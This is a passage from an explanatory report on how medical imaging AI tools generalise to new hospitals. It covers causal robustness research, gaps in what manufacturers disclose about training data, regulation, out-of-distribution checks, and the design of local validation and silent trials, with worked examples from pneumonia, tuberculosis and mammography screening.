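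Another of their cases is predicting whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. One possible input is a prescription for donepezil, a drug that treats the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. In a clinic that prescribes it late, the prescription is a sign that severe dementia is near. A model trained there would overestimate the risk at a clinic that prescribes the drug at the first symptoms.

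The framework is a procedure for reasoning, and its skin example illustrates the procedure but doesn't test it in an experiment. Butler and colleagues say that no algorithm can handle every shift, that causal diagrams are often incomplete or wrong, and that some changes in how a hospital works may be hard to describe formally.

The causal diagram matters most when the supposed shortcut is a patient characteristic. Jones and colleagues compare two datasets in which a disease is more common in one group than another, for reasons the data alone can't show. In the first, older people have more Alzheimer's disease. Age is a real risk factor and will remain one, so adversarial training that removes signs of age from a brain scan model would make the model worse. In the second, skin cancer appears more common in one racial group because groups differ in access to dermatology clinics. A model should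 not carry that difference into a setting with equal access, so removing signs of race may be appropriate.

A correction that works on the original data may not work at new hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues reported this in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024) for fairness corrections, which aim to make a model similarly accurate for different groups of patients. The newer benchmark by Müller and Berens shows that training can suppress a strong association with sex, but it doesn't show whether the benefit would persist at another hospital.

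The evidence for causal methods in general has a similar gap. Abdelsamea and colleagues reviewed more than 82 imaging studies that combine causal reasoning with transfer between settings. They consider it largely unverified whether the networks learn causes or correlations that happen to be stable, because most studies report only performance measures such as the AUC. They also warn that strict invariance can suppress differences between patients that matter for diagnosis.

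### A theorem and an experiment that seem to disagree

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves Pearl's claim that robustness requires a causal model, though only for a very demanding kind of robustness. The proof concerns an agent, such as a diagnostic classifier, that observes part of its environment and makes a decision with a known payoff. Something in the environment then changes, and the agent learns what has changed but receives no new training data. Its regret is the gap between its average payoff and the best possible average payoff.

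According to the theorem, if an agent has no regret under every one of a very large set of changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the payoff. This holds for all tasks of this kind except rare, finely tuned ones. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret.

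A simplified example shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. Suppose an agent has to decide, without seeing an image, whether to flag a patient, and flagging is worthwhile if the probability of pneumonia exceeds 0.3. Now imagine a change that gives pneumonia to a randomly chosen fraction q of patients, while the rest have it at the usual rate π. Flagging becomes worthwhile when

q + (1 − q)π = 0.3

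If the agent starts flagging patients at q = 0.125, then π must be 0.2. An observer could repeat this test after making every patient severely ill, and again after moving every patient to a portable X-ray machine. If severe illness causes pneumonia and portable machines don't, the switching point will move only in the first case. The observer can then infer that the causal diagram has an arrow from severe illness to pneumonia but none from portable machines to pneumonia.

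The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. It also requires the agent to make good decisions after changes to any relevant variable, including those it can't observe. Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions immediately, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases affect symptoms.

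An experiment from the same year seems to support the opposite conclusion. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used 16 prediction tasks based on tables of data about people, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they selected the features that almost certainly influence the outcome. They trained some models on only these features and others on all available features, then tested them on a different group, such as patients of another race.

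In all 16 tasks, the models that used all the features were more accurate than the causal models on both the original group and the new one, and their accuracy fell no more between groups. The result held when the researchers used a broader selection of possible causes. IRM and similar methods, which they could test on eight of the tasks, generally did about as well as ordinary models restricted to causal features. None of the tasks used images, but Nastl and Hardt cite earlier image experiments by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in which no method designed for new settings consistently beat ordinary training.

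Restricting a model to causes can discard useful information. In the diabetes task, only four of the 25 features counted as clear causes, among them education and past smoking. High blood pressure and heart disease were excluded because diabetes makes them more likely, but that is also why they help to identify it. Adding such effects back improved accuracy on the new groups. The restriction makes little sense for diagnostic imaging, because a radiograph shows the effects of pneumonia, and a model limited to causes could not use the white patches in the lungs.

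*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three of the tasks in which the causal models had fared worst. Many features classified as causal had an unstable relation to the outcome, and many of the others had a stable one. Some features may have been misclassified, or the data may have lacked important causes. When the researchers ran a simulation that reversed the effect of the non-causal features between training and testing, the causal model did better. They come from the same research hub as several of the framework's developers, but they largely agree with Nastl and Hardt, who say their own findings show that the assumptions of causal theory rarely hold in data like theirs and don't contradict the theory itself.

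The theorem and the experiment are compatible because they cover different ranges of shifts. Nastl and Hardt tested particular, naturally occurring shifts, many of them probably mild. A comparable shift in the two-hospital example is a move to a hospital where the marker agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of cases, and a model that ignores the marker still scores five points lower. The theorem concerns agents that do well under nearly every possible shift, including complete reversals.

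It also doesn't imply that such agents should use only causes or only stable cues. An agent that knows why staff place the marker, and learns that staff at the new hospital mostly mark harmless lesions, can treat the marker as evidence that a lesion is harmless and be right for 90% of patients. The invariant classifier, which ignores the marker, is right for only 75%.

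## How can a hospital tell whether its data match the training data?

Most diagnostic image tools receive only the image, without the information about a new hospital that they would need to adjust their decisions, so the hospital's staff have to look for differences from the training data. They can describe their own patients and machines fairly easily, but it is harder to find out what the training data contained because manufacturers publish little about it. Even if staff have both sets of images, a statistical comparison shows only whether they differ. It doesn't establish how accurate the tool will be, because a tool can be accurate on images unlike its training data and inaccurate on images that closely resemble them.

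### What to compare

Suppose a hospital is considering a pneumonia detector for its emergency department, and the manufacturer has agreed to describe the training data. The entries in the table below are invented, but the same rows would work for most imaging tools.

| | Training data | This hospital | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients and referral route | Adults, mostly from hospital wards | Emergency patients, 6% of them children | Scores for children are guesswork |
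| Prevalence | 10% | 4% | Scores are too high |
| Severity | Many advanced cases | Mostly early cases | The tool misses more cases |
| Scanner and its software | Makes A and B | Make A in the X-ray room, make C at the bedside | The threshold is wrong for make C |
| Acquisition protocol | Most patients standing | A third lying down | The heart and any fluid look different |
| Image processing | Default contrast | Extra sharpening since last year | All scores may shift |
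| Definition of the label | The report mentions pneumonia, even as a possibility | Two radiologists agree that it is present | Accuracy figures aren't comparable |

Much of the third column comes from records the hospital already has. A radiograph's file header normally lists the make of machine, its software version and often the patient's position. For CT scans, *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a review that has not yet been peer reviewed, also lists slice thickness, the timing of contrast dye and the reconstruction kernel, a filter that makes the image sharper or smoother. To fill in prevalence and severity, staff have to look up diagnoses.

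Prevalence is the only row whose effect staff can calculate in advance. If the tool keeps the 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity from the earlier example, then among 1,000 patients it will correctly flag 30 of the 40 with pneumonia and falsely flag 48 others. Only 38% of its flags will be correct, compared with 62.5% at a prevalence of 10%. A score of 0.50 will correspond to a pneumonia probability of about 0.27. But this calculation assumes pneumonia looks the same in both places, and the severity row suggests it doesn't.

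The hospital can use the other rows to find possible problems, but not to estimate how large they will be. Saiviroonporn, Tongdee and Wongveerasin found in *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness* (2024) that a model trained on radiographs of general patients did not generalise well to a local intensive care unit, but they could not say why. A review, *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019), cites a chest radiograph tool whose specificity at one fixed threshold ranged from 56.6% to 100% across five datasets.

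Staff should also check combinations of features. The training data might include children and bedside images but no bedside images of children, and a table that lists each feature separately would not show this. In the example, the training data have no images from the make of bedside machine the hospital uses, and those machines probably image the sickest patients, so the table should have a separate row for that combination.

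### What manufacturers disclose

Few hospitals could learn from public documents what data a product was trained on. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, a 2024 survey of 14 commercial products, found that all 14 came with a specification of the images they accept, but far fewer came with any information about their training data.

| Information about the training data | Products that disclosed it (of 14) |
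|---|---|
| Where the data came from | 5 |
| Number of cases in each class | 5 |
| When the data were collected | 3 |
| How the cases were labelled | 3 |
| Which imaging devices were used | 2 |

In *From resistance to reliance*, a 2026 interview study on radiologists' trust in AI, nine of 18 participants wanted to know which patients' data a tool had been trained on. According to Coleman (2026), in *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, manufacturers have reasons not to disclose this. Training data are valuable intellectual property, and a company may fear that critics will shame it for a lack of demographic diversity.

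Evidence about the patients a tool was tested on can partly make up for missing information about its training data. If the tool has already worked well on emergency patients imaged with make C, the hospital has less need to know whether the training data included such patients. However, public summaries of US devices rarely describe the test patients either. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. The summaries gave a sample size for 323 of them (47%), study sites for 127 (18%) and patient demographics for 31 (4.5%). Newer summaries may be somewhat better. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices from 2024, and 15.5% of their summaries reported race or ethnicity.

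Journal articles contain more information, though still not enough. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI for radiology* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 validation studies of 252 products. Of these studies, 392 included the number of patients in different groups by sex, age, or race or ethnicity. Only 77 included both the size of a group and the tool's performance in it. Chest radiograph studies included subgroup results more often than most (24 of 79), but newer studies were not significantly more likely to include them than older ones.

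An overall figure can conceal a lot about a subgroup. Walston and colleagues calculate the lowest sensitivity a group could have:

lowest sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of patients

They apply this to Lunit Insight CXR, a chest radiograph product with an average sensitivity of 84% across the studies they collected, in which women made up 47% of patients. At that sensitivity, the product misses 16 of every 100 patients with disease. If all 16 were women, it would detect disease in only 31 of the 47 women, or 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, the lowest possible sensitivity is zero, because all 14 could be among the 16 missed. The calculation shows that a hospital with mostly female patients can't rely on the 84%, although such extremes are unlikely and the calculation is no evidence that the product performs badly in women.

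### What regulators require

Of the 691 US devices, 668 reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, as Abulibdeh and colleagues explain in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). A new kind of device can take the De Novo route, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Neither route requires proof that the training data resemble a particular hospital's data.

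Abulibdeh and colleagues also found registered clinical trials for only 34 of the 1,357 cleared devices, including three of the 1,059 radiology devices. The three devices with evidence on patient outcomes are among these 34. The researchers searched for trials using links in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed trials that began after clearance.

European rules on medical devices require a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and the highest-risk class (*The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*, 2023), so most AI tools have no such summary. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will require the data used to train and test high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software, to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. As far as that purpose requires, the data will also have to reflect the geographical, contextual,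 behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system.

Manufacturers can meet this duty for the general range of hospitals they have in mind, so it doesn't guarantee that the training data match any particular hospital's data. Article 26 requires hospitals to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. Article 13 may help them, because it requires instructions for use to include relevant information about the training data where appropriate.

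None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products already subject to EU product-safety law, including medical devices.

### Training a classifier to tell the images apart

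If the manufacturer shares some training images, or used a public collection, staff can compare those images directly with their own. They could train a classifier on 1,000 images from each source to identify where an image came from, then test it on 400 images from other patients, half from each source. If both sources have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than chance, so its accuracy should fall between about 45% and 55%. A clearly higher accuracy means that the distributions differ.

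The classifier can also point to the unfamiliar images. Suppose it saw equal numbers from both sources and gives well-calibrated probabilities. If c is the probability that an image is local, then

P_local(X) / P_train(X) = c / (1 − c)

With c = 0.8, images of this kind are four times as common at the hospital as in the training data. With c = 0.99, they are 99 times as common, and the tool was probably trained on few of them. A radiologist can look through the highest-scoring images to see what they have in common.

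The test will nearly always find a difference, because networks can tell almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. The difference may be harmless, such as a border that the diagnostic tool crops before analysing the image. Staff should therefore prepare both sets of images as the tool would before comparing them. Some remaining differences may still not affect the diagnosis.

The opposite error, missing a difference that matters, is more dangerous. Suppose the hospital serves a mining region where 20 of every 1,000 patients have lungs scarred by silica dust. The training data include no such patients, but the hospital's other images match the training images. The best possible classifier recognises the scarred lungs as local and labels every other image as training data, so it is right 51% of the time. A test on 400 images can't distinguish that accuracy from guessing. If five of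 the 20 patients with scarred lungs have pneumonia and the tool misses all five, its sensitivity at this hospital drops from 75% to about 66%.

A classifier that uses only images also can't detect differences in how the label is defined. Even a perfect match wouldn't make the tool safe, because it would still have the weaknesses it had on its training data, such as the pneumothorax model's poorer results in patients without a chest drain.

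### Checking one patient at a time

Comparing whole collections of images helps a hospital decide whether to adopt a tool and later check whether its data have drifted. A doctor with one patient instead needs to know whether that patient's image is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those in the training data.

A common approach is to calculate how far the image's embedding lies from those of the training images. The distance to the nearest few training images is one option. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, D, which takes into account how the numbers in an embedding usually vary together:

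D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the image's embedding, μ is the average training embedding, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how strongly each pair is correlated.

Suppose the embedding contains only the height and width of the lungs, measured in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. For height x and width y, the formula becomes

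D² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19

A patient whose lungs are 1.5 standard deviations taller and wider than average has a D² of 2.4. A second patient, whose lungs are equally tall but 1.5 standard deviations narrower than average, has a D² of 45. Neither of the second patient's measurements is unusual on its own, but the combination is very rare. If the measurements follow a bell curve, an alarm set at 9.2 would go off for only 1% of patients like those in the training data, and it would flag the second patient.

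A hospital can't tell from the distance alone whether a diagnosis is right. An image with a large distance may still be diagnosed correctly, because its unusual feature may not matter for the disease. An early pneumonia in an otherwise typical chest changes only a small part of the image, so the distance may be unremarkable even when the tool misses the disease.

Coleman proposes a service called Digital Similarity Analysis that would offer such checks for every patient. He directs the AI programme of the Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank that favours market-based health policy and says it takes no money from industry (Paragon Health Institute, 2026). Before using a device, the hospital would send the patient's image to the secure service, run by the manufacturer or another company. The service would compare it with the images used to train and test the device, without revealing them.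 If the image is an outlier, the doctor could avoid using the device, have someone check its result, or give the result less weight.

The similarity score would combine four measures: the image's overall similarity to the training images, the share of training images that are very similar to it, its overall similarity to the test images, and its similarity to the closest test image. Similarity to the test images would count for more because the manufacturer checked the device's performance on those.

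The check would not require hospitals to see confidential data, and it could detect a new scanner as well as an unusual patient. It would also avoid judging patients by demographic group alone. Coleman rightly argues that a patient can belong to a well-represented group and still have an image unlike any in the training data.

But Coleman reports no test of the method. He acknowledges that an outlier result doesn't predict a failure, and that researchers still have to establish how dissimilar an image must be to justify an alert. Choosing a measure of similarity may be harder than he suggests. His candidates include general-purpose measures that compare brightness and contrast. He wants to avoid copying the features each device extracts, partly because these are trade secrets, so the result may depend on details the device ignores. As with the foundation models described earlier, the images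 rated most similar may share a hospital rather than a diagnosis. A hospital with a new make of scanner might get an alert for nearly every patient.

The proposed score also leaves out whether the device read the similar test images correctly. A patient's image could closely resemble 50 test images that the device misread and still count as a safe case. The service could instead report the device's accuracy on the most similar test images, if there were enough of them.

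Coleman suggests a pilot in the US Veterans Health Administration, which runs 1,380 facilities. The pilot would be useful only if it compared the device's error rates on flagged and unflagged images. If the rates were about the same, the alerts would only add work.

### Estimating the loss from training data alone

A manufacturer could also use its training data to estimate how accurate a tool will be elsewhere. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose training a second model on scrambled images. Their program randomly rearranges the pixels of each image, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the mix of bright and dark values. If the second model can still predict the disease, the researchers assume that it uses traces of the scanner or its settings, and that the original model relies on these too. They subtract this advantage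 over chance:

estimated AUC elsewhere = internal AUC − AUC on scrambled images + 0.5

The table shows six of their 11 comparisons. Small discrepancies in the estimates are due to rounding.

| Trained on | Tested on | Internal AUC | Scrambled AUC | Estimate | Actual AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston radiographs | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Boston radiographs | NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
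| Stanford radiographs | Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Stanford radiographs | NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Public COVID-19 radiographs | Toronto | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Electrocardiograms (PTB-XL collection) | Russia | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

In eight of the 11 comparisons, the estimate was closer to the actual AUC than the internal AUC was. The estimate would have shown the developers of the COVID-19 model that its nearly perfect score was largely spurious. Ong Ly and colleagues also tested the scrambled-image models on scrambled images from elsewhere. The average AUC was only 0.52, which supports their assumption that most of the information that survives scrambling is specific to the source.

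The estimates are reported as accurate to within 4% on average, but overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in this average. The average absolute error across the 11 comparisons is about 0.05. For the electrocardiograms, the estimate was 0.18 too low, which might have led a developer to abandon a model that still worked moderately well.

The method can err in both directions. Scrambling the pixels preserves some real signs of disease, such as the overall whitening that fluid in the chest causes on a radiograph, and the formula wrongly subtracts them. Scrambling also removes some shortcuts. If one hospital puts its printed marker in the left corner and another in the right, the mix of bright and dark pixels is the same, so the second model can't learn the difference. Ong Ly and colleagues warn that the estimate is therefore not a guaranteed minimum.

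A hospital can't apply the method without the training data. Even if the manufacturer applies it, the formula uses no data from the hospital, so the Boston model gets the same estimated AUC of 0.73 for Stanford, the NIH and everywhere else. Its actual accuracy also depends on how developers build the model and prepare the images. Seven other networks that Rafferty and Rajan trained on Boston radiographs reached only 0.50 to 0.58 at Stanford. An estimated AUC also doesn't show whether the operating threshold will suit local scanners. To find that out, the hospital has to run the tool on its own cases.

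## What should be tested locally before a system is used?

In a local test, staff run the tool on the hospital's own cases and compare its output with diagnoses they obtained without it. They should decide what the tool is for and which error rates they will accept before seeing any results, since it's tempting afterwards to accept whatever the test shows. They then collect cases, measure accuracy overall and in important groups, and set the threshold. Finally, they try the tool on live cases with its output hidden, and the hospital then decides whether to use, restrict or reject it.

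### Deciding what is good enough

Suppose the emergency department wants the pneumonia detector to move suspicious images to the top of the reading list. A radiologist still reads every image, so if the tool misses a patient's pneumonia, she waits her normal turn. If doctors instead discharge unflagged patients before a radiologist has read their images, a miss can send someone home untreated. A sensitivity of 75% might be tolerable for ordering the reading list but not for deciding whom to discharge.

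For the second use, the hospital might require a sensitivity of at least 85% and false alarms in at most 10% of patients without pneumonia. It should require the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 85%. If it checks only the measured sensitivity, a tool whose true sensitivity is exactly 85% will pass about half the time.

### How many patients the test needs

The number of diseased patients needed to estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is approximately

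n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 diseased patients. That is enough to measure the sensitivity, but too few for a good tool to pass reliably. If the true sensitivity is 90% and the lower end of the interval must reach 85%, the hospital needs about 360 diseased patients to give the tool an 80% chance of passing.

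Finding 138 diseased patients can take a long time. The World Health Organization (WHO) has worked through this problem for software that checks chest radiographs for tuberculosis. Its toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021), is for programmes that have already decided to use such software and need a threshold. In the main design, staff recruit eligible people consecutively and give everyone a radiograph and a sputum test, whatever the software's score. WHO assumes each sputum test costs $13 and gives the example of a site that can do ten a day, 20 days a month. The table applies those figures to a sensitivity near 90%.

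| Share with tuberculosis | People needed | Cost of sputum tests | Time at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27,600 | $358,800 | 11.5 years |
| 1% | 13,800 | $179,400 | 5.8 years |
| 2% | 6,900 | $89,700 | 2.9 years |
| 10% | 1,380 | $17,940 | 7 months |
| 20% | 690 | $8,970 | 3.5 months |

In the emergency department, where 4% of patients have pneumonia, finding 138 cases would require about 3,450 consecutive patients. Staff could use their images from last year's archive, provided the machines and patients have not changed much since. Pneumonia has no definitive test equivalent to the sputum test, so two radiologists could read each image without seeing the software's score. A third could resolve disagreements, and the patient's later course could serve as a further check.

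Testers need to check the patients the tool doesn't flag, even though this takes more work. If the tool flags 30 of 40 patients with pneumonia and testers check only flagged patients, they won't find the ten it missed, and they will measure its sensitivity as 100% instead of 75%.

One compromise is to check every flagged patient and a random tenth of the others. This gives a good estimate of false alarms but a poor estimate of missed cases. In 3,450 patients, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag about 290, of whom 124 have pneumonia, and leave 3,160 unflagged, of whom 14 have it. The radiologists would then read about 606 images instead of 3,450. But the sample of 316 unflagged patients would contain only one or two with pneumonia. One would lead to an estimate of ten missed cases and a sensitivity of 93%, while two would lead to an estimate of 20 missed cases and a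 sensitivity of 86%.

### Adding extra cases of disease

Hospitals can avoid most of the recruitment by choosing patients whose diagnosis they already know, which is called enriched or case-control sampling. WHO's alternative design needs 276 people, 138 with tuberculosis and 138 without.

A test sample whose prevalence differs from that of the clinic's patients distorts measures that depend on prevalence, such as calibration and the share of flags that are correct. Staff can correct for this with Bayes' rule, as described earlier, if they know the true prevalence.

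A difference in severity is harder to correct. Suppose the software detects 95% of advanced tuberculosis and 60% of early tuberculosis. Its sensitivity will be 91.5% in clinic records where 90% of cases are advanced, but 70.5% in a community screening programme where only 30% are. WHO therefore advises against using clinic patients to calibrate software for community screening. It suggests using records from earlier screening surveys instead, though it considers a fully representative sample very difficult to achieve even with these.

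### Measuring ranking and threshold separately

Once the cases are ready, staff should calculate the AUC, the sensitivity and specificity at the supplied threshold, and the calibration. A preprint by Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, shows why the AUC alone is not enough. The researchers trained two models on NIH radiographs, a convolutional network and a transformer, which is a newer design. They set a threshold for each finding on NIH images and left it unchanged when they tested the models on 720 radiographs from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Neither model is a commercial product.

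| | Model | At NIH | At the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC, eight findings, Stanford | Convolutional | 0.857 | 0.824 |
| | Transformer | 0.844 | 0.803 |
| Mean AUC, ten findings, Hanoi | Convolutional | 0.829 | 0.893 |
| | Transformer | 0.817 | 0.886 |
| Sensitivity for oedema, Stanford | Convolutional | 42.4% | 0.8% |
| Sensitivity for enlarged heart, Stanford | Convolutional | 40.9% | 13.6% |
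| Sensitivity for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), Stanford | Transformer | 49.5% | 70.0% |
| Sensitivity for fibrosis, Hanoi | Transformer | 20.2% | 44.7% |

The AUC fell slightly at Stanford and rose in Hanoi, where five radiologists had agreed on each label. Chapagai and colleagues think it rose because these labels were cleaner than the NIH labels, which a program had extracted from reports. But at Stanford the convolutional network flagged only one of 121 patients with oedema (fluid in the lungs), and the transformer flagged none. Both models still tended to rank these patients above those without oedema, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.76, so a lower threshold would have flagged many of them.

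Prevalence can't explain the missed oedema. Oedema was more common in the Stanford set (17%) than in the NIH test set (2%), but a difference in prevalence alone doesn't change sensitivity. The patients with oedema must have received lower scores, perhaps because the images looked different, the oedema was milder or the radiologists defined it differently. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

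The AUCs also contrast with those of Rafferty and Rajan, whose NIH-trained networks ranked Stanford patients no better than chance. The two teams prepared the images differently and used different labels, which may explain the contrast. One model's result at a site may not apply to another model there, so a hospital has to test the exact product and version it plans to use.

The averages should then be broken down by scanner, age group, ward and any other factor that might affect the image. Each group needs enough cases for a separate estimate. If 30 of the 138 patients with pneumonia had their radiograph taken on the bedside machine and the tool flags 27 of them, its sensitivity there is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 97%. This rules out a very large fall in sensitivity but doesn't show that the tool meets the 85% limit, because the interval extends below it.

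WHO notes that tuberculosis detection software has lower specificity in people with HIV. Some evidence suggests it is also less accurate in people over 55 and in those with scarring from earlier tuberculosis. A programme that wants a separate threshold for people with HIV, and expects a sensitivity of 70%, needs 323 people in each of the four combinations of tuberculosis and HIV status.

### Can a heatmap replace the labels?

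Many tools display a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the score. If wrong flags came with implausible heatmaps, a hospital could find the errors without first confirming each patient's diagnosis. Chapagai and colleagues tested this idea on 303,768 decisions per model, each about one finding on one radiograph.

They measured plausibility by how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest:

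enrichment = share of the heat inside the chest / share of the image that the chest occupies

If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, the enrichment is 1.5. An evenly spread heatmap has an enrichment of 1. Enrichment was compared with the model's confidence, measured by how far the model's score lay from the threshold and how little that score changed when the image was mirrored.

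Distance from the threshold separated correct flags from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.69, depending on the model and site, which is modest but better than chance in every case. When the researchers combined both confidence measures at NIH and added enrichment, the AUC for flagged findings changed by −0.023 to +0.005. The confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011 at any site.

Adding enrichment made error detection worse for the convolutional network in Hanoi. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps had been wrong slightly more often, so the combined measure treated concentration as a sign of error. The relation was reversed in Hanoi, probably in part because the models flagged a different mix of findings there. Refitting the measure with local labels still gave no reliable improvement for flags, although it helped identify some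 missed findings.

The heatmaps probably failed because a false alarm for pneumonia usually comes from something in the lungs that resembles pneumonia, so the heatmap highlights the right place. A model that used a chest drain as a shortcut could also produce a plausible heatmap, because the drain is inside the chest. The study tested only one measure of plausibility and didn't ask radiologists to use the heatmaps, so heatmaps could still have other uses. But a hospital has no good reason to accept them in place of local diagnoses.

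Confidence was more useful in practice than enrichment. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. The share fell to 42.1% in the half of flags with the highest confidence, and to 50.3% in the half with the highest enrichment.

### Setting a threshold in Manila

Tuberculosis programmes have more experience than most hospitals with choosing thresholds, because many of the software products they use to read radiographs come without one. The software gives each radiograph a score, usually from 0 to 100, and people who score above the threshold have a sputum test. WHO calls local calibration "essential" in its screening guideline because the accuracy of the same software at the same threshold varied widely between settings. WHO's toolkit includes an online calculator that uses local scores and sputum results to work out the sensitivity, specificity, missed cases and testing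 costs at every possible threshold. The programme then has to decide how many extra tests it will pay for to find one more case.

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler procedure that Médecins Sans Frontières used with a mobile X-ray truck in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. The team began with 641 earlier radiographs, from which radiologists had referred 224 people (35%) for a sputum test. When the team ranked the same images by the software's score, the 224th highest score was 27. The team chose a slightly lower threshold of 25 to avoid missing cases at the start.

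The laboratory's capacity limited how low the threshold could go. It could test about 30 people referred by the software per day, and the truck screened up to 87, so the software could refer at most 35%. In the first two weeks it referred 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28. After eight months, the team looked at the test results by score and raised the threshold again, to 32.

| Threshold | Sputum tests | Cases found | Cases lost compared with 28 |
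|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | – |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 7 (2%) |
| 60 (recommended by the manufacturer) | 639 | 252 | 88 (26%) |

Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 saved 402 tests but missed seven more cases, or about 57 tests saved for each case missed. At WHO's assumed price per test, finding each of those seven people would have cost the programme around $750. The manufacturer's threshold would have saved far more tests but missed more than a quarter of the cases.

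These percentages count only the cases that the programme could find. People who scored below the threshold and had no symptoms never had a sputum test. Nobody knows how many of them had tuberculosis, so the true sensitivity at a threshold of 28 or 32 is unknown. Matching the radiologists' referral rate doesn't solve this, because the radiologists may have referred too few people or the wrong ones. WHO's design avoids the problem by testing everyone. Carnimeo and colleagues call it the most scientifically rigorous approach but consider it impractical for some programmes.

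The laboratory limit is still a legitimate part of the decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, similarly concludes that the value of such software depends on its accuracy, the threshold, and the capacity for confirmatory tests. In an emergency department, the corresponding limit might be how many urgent images the radiologists can read in an hour.

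Hospitals should also ask who can change the threshold. According to training slides from the Stop TB Partnership, an international tuberculosis organisation, only the manufacturer can change it in the tuberculosis software the slides cover. Whoever changes it, staff should check the new threshold on cases that weren't used to choose it, because a threshold nearly always looks best on the data used to set it.

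### A silent trial

Live cases can provide that check. In a silent trial, the tool processes images as they arrive, but the clinicians treating the patients don't see its output. The trial also shows whether every scanner sends its images to the software, how many images the software rejects and how long the results take, none of which can be tested on an archive. The London mammography trial described earlier was silent, and within about two weeks it exposed a threshold that produced far too many recalls.

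Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues report another in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). Mia, a commercial mammography program, ran silently for eight months in South Birmingham's breast screening service. The human readers recalled 416 women, of whom 78 had cancer. The software had flagged 58 of the 78, or 74% (95% confidence interval about 64% to 83%).

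The comparison favours the human readers because it starts from cancers that they had found. The software also seems to have flagged 604 women whom the readers had not recalled. After a review, the service recalled six of them, and two had cancer. Other cancers among the 604 might be found only years later. The abstract doesn't give the number of women screened, so the specificity can't be calculated. It is also a brief 2023 conference report on one product, and provides little evidence of how current software would perform.

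Those two cancers show why a hospital should decide, before a silent trial begins, whether anyone will review the software's output during the trial. If nobody looks at it until the end, a patient whose disease the software flagged may go untreated. If staff review disagreements as they arise, they can act on such findings, but the trial is no longer completely silent. A reasonable compromise is for a separate radiologist to review the disagreements quickly and contact the treating doctor only about a probable missed diagnosis.

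### Use, restrict or reject

If the pneumonia detector meets both limits in the archive and again in the silent trial, the hospital can start using it for the purpose it tested. If it meets them on the fixed X-ray machine but not at the bedside, the hospital can restrict it to the fixed machine. If no threshold satisfies both limits, which happens when the AUC is too low, the hospital should reject the detector or ask the manufacturer to retrain it.

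Passing these tests doesn't show that patients will benefit. *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology* (Navarro-Ballester, 2026) proposes, but does not test, a conceptual framework that distinguishes technical validity (accuracy on a set of cases), workflow validity (whether the tool fits into clinical work) and clinical validity (whether it improves decisions or outcomes). The archive test covers only technical validity, and a silent trial adds some evidence about workflow. Neither can show whether radiologists will come to trust the tool too much, or whether an earlier flag changes anybody's treatment. To find out, the hospital needs a study in which clinicians see the output, ideally with a randomised comparison group.

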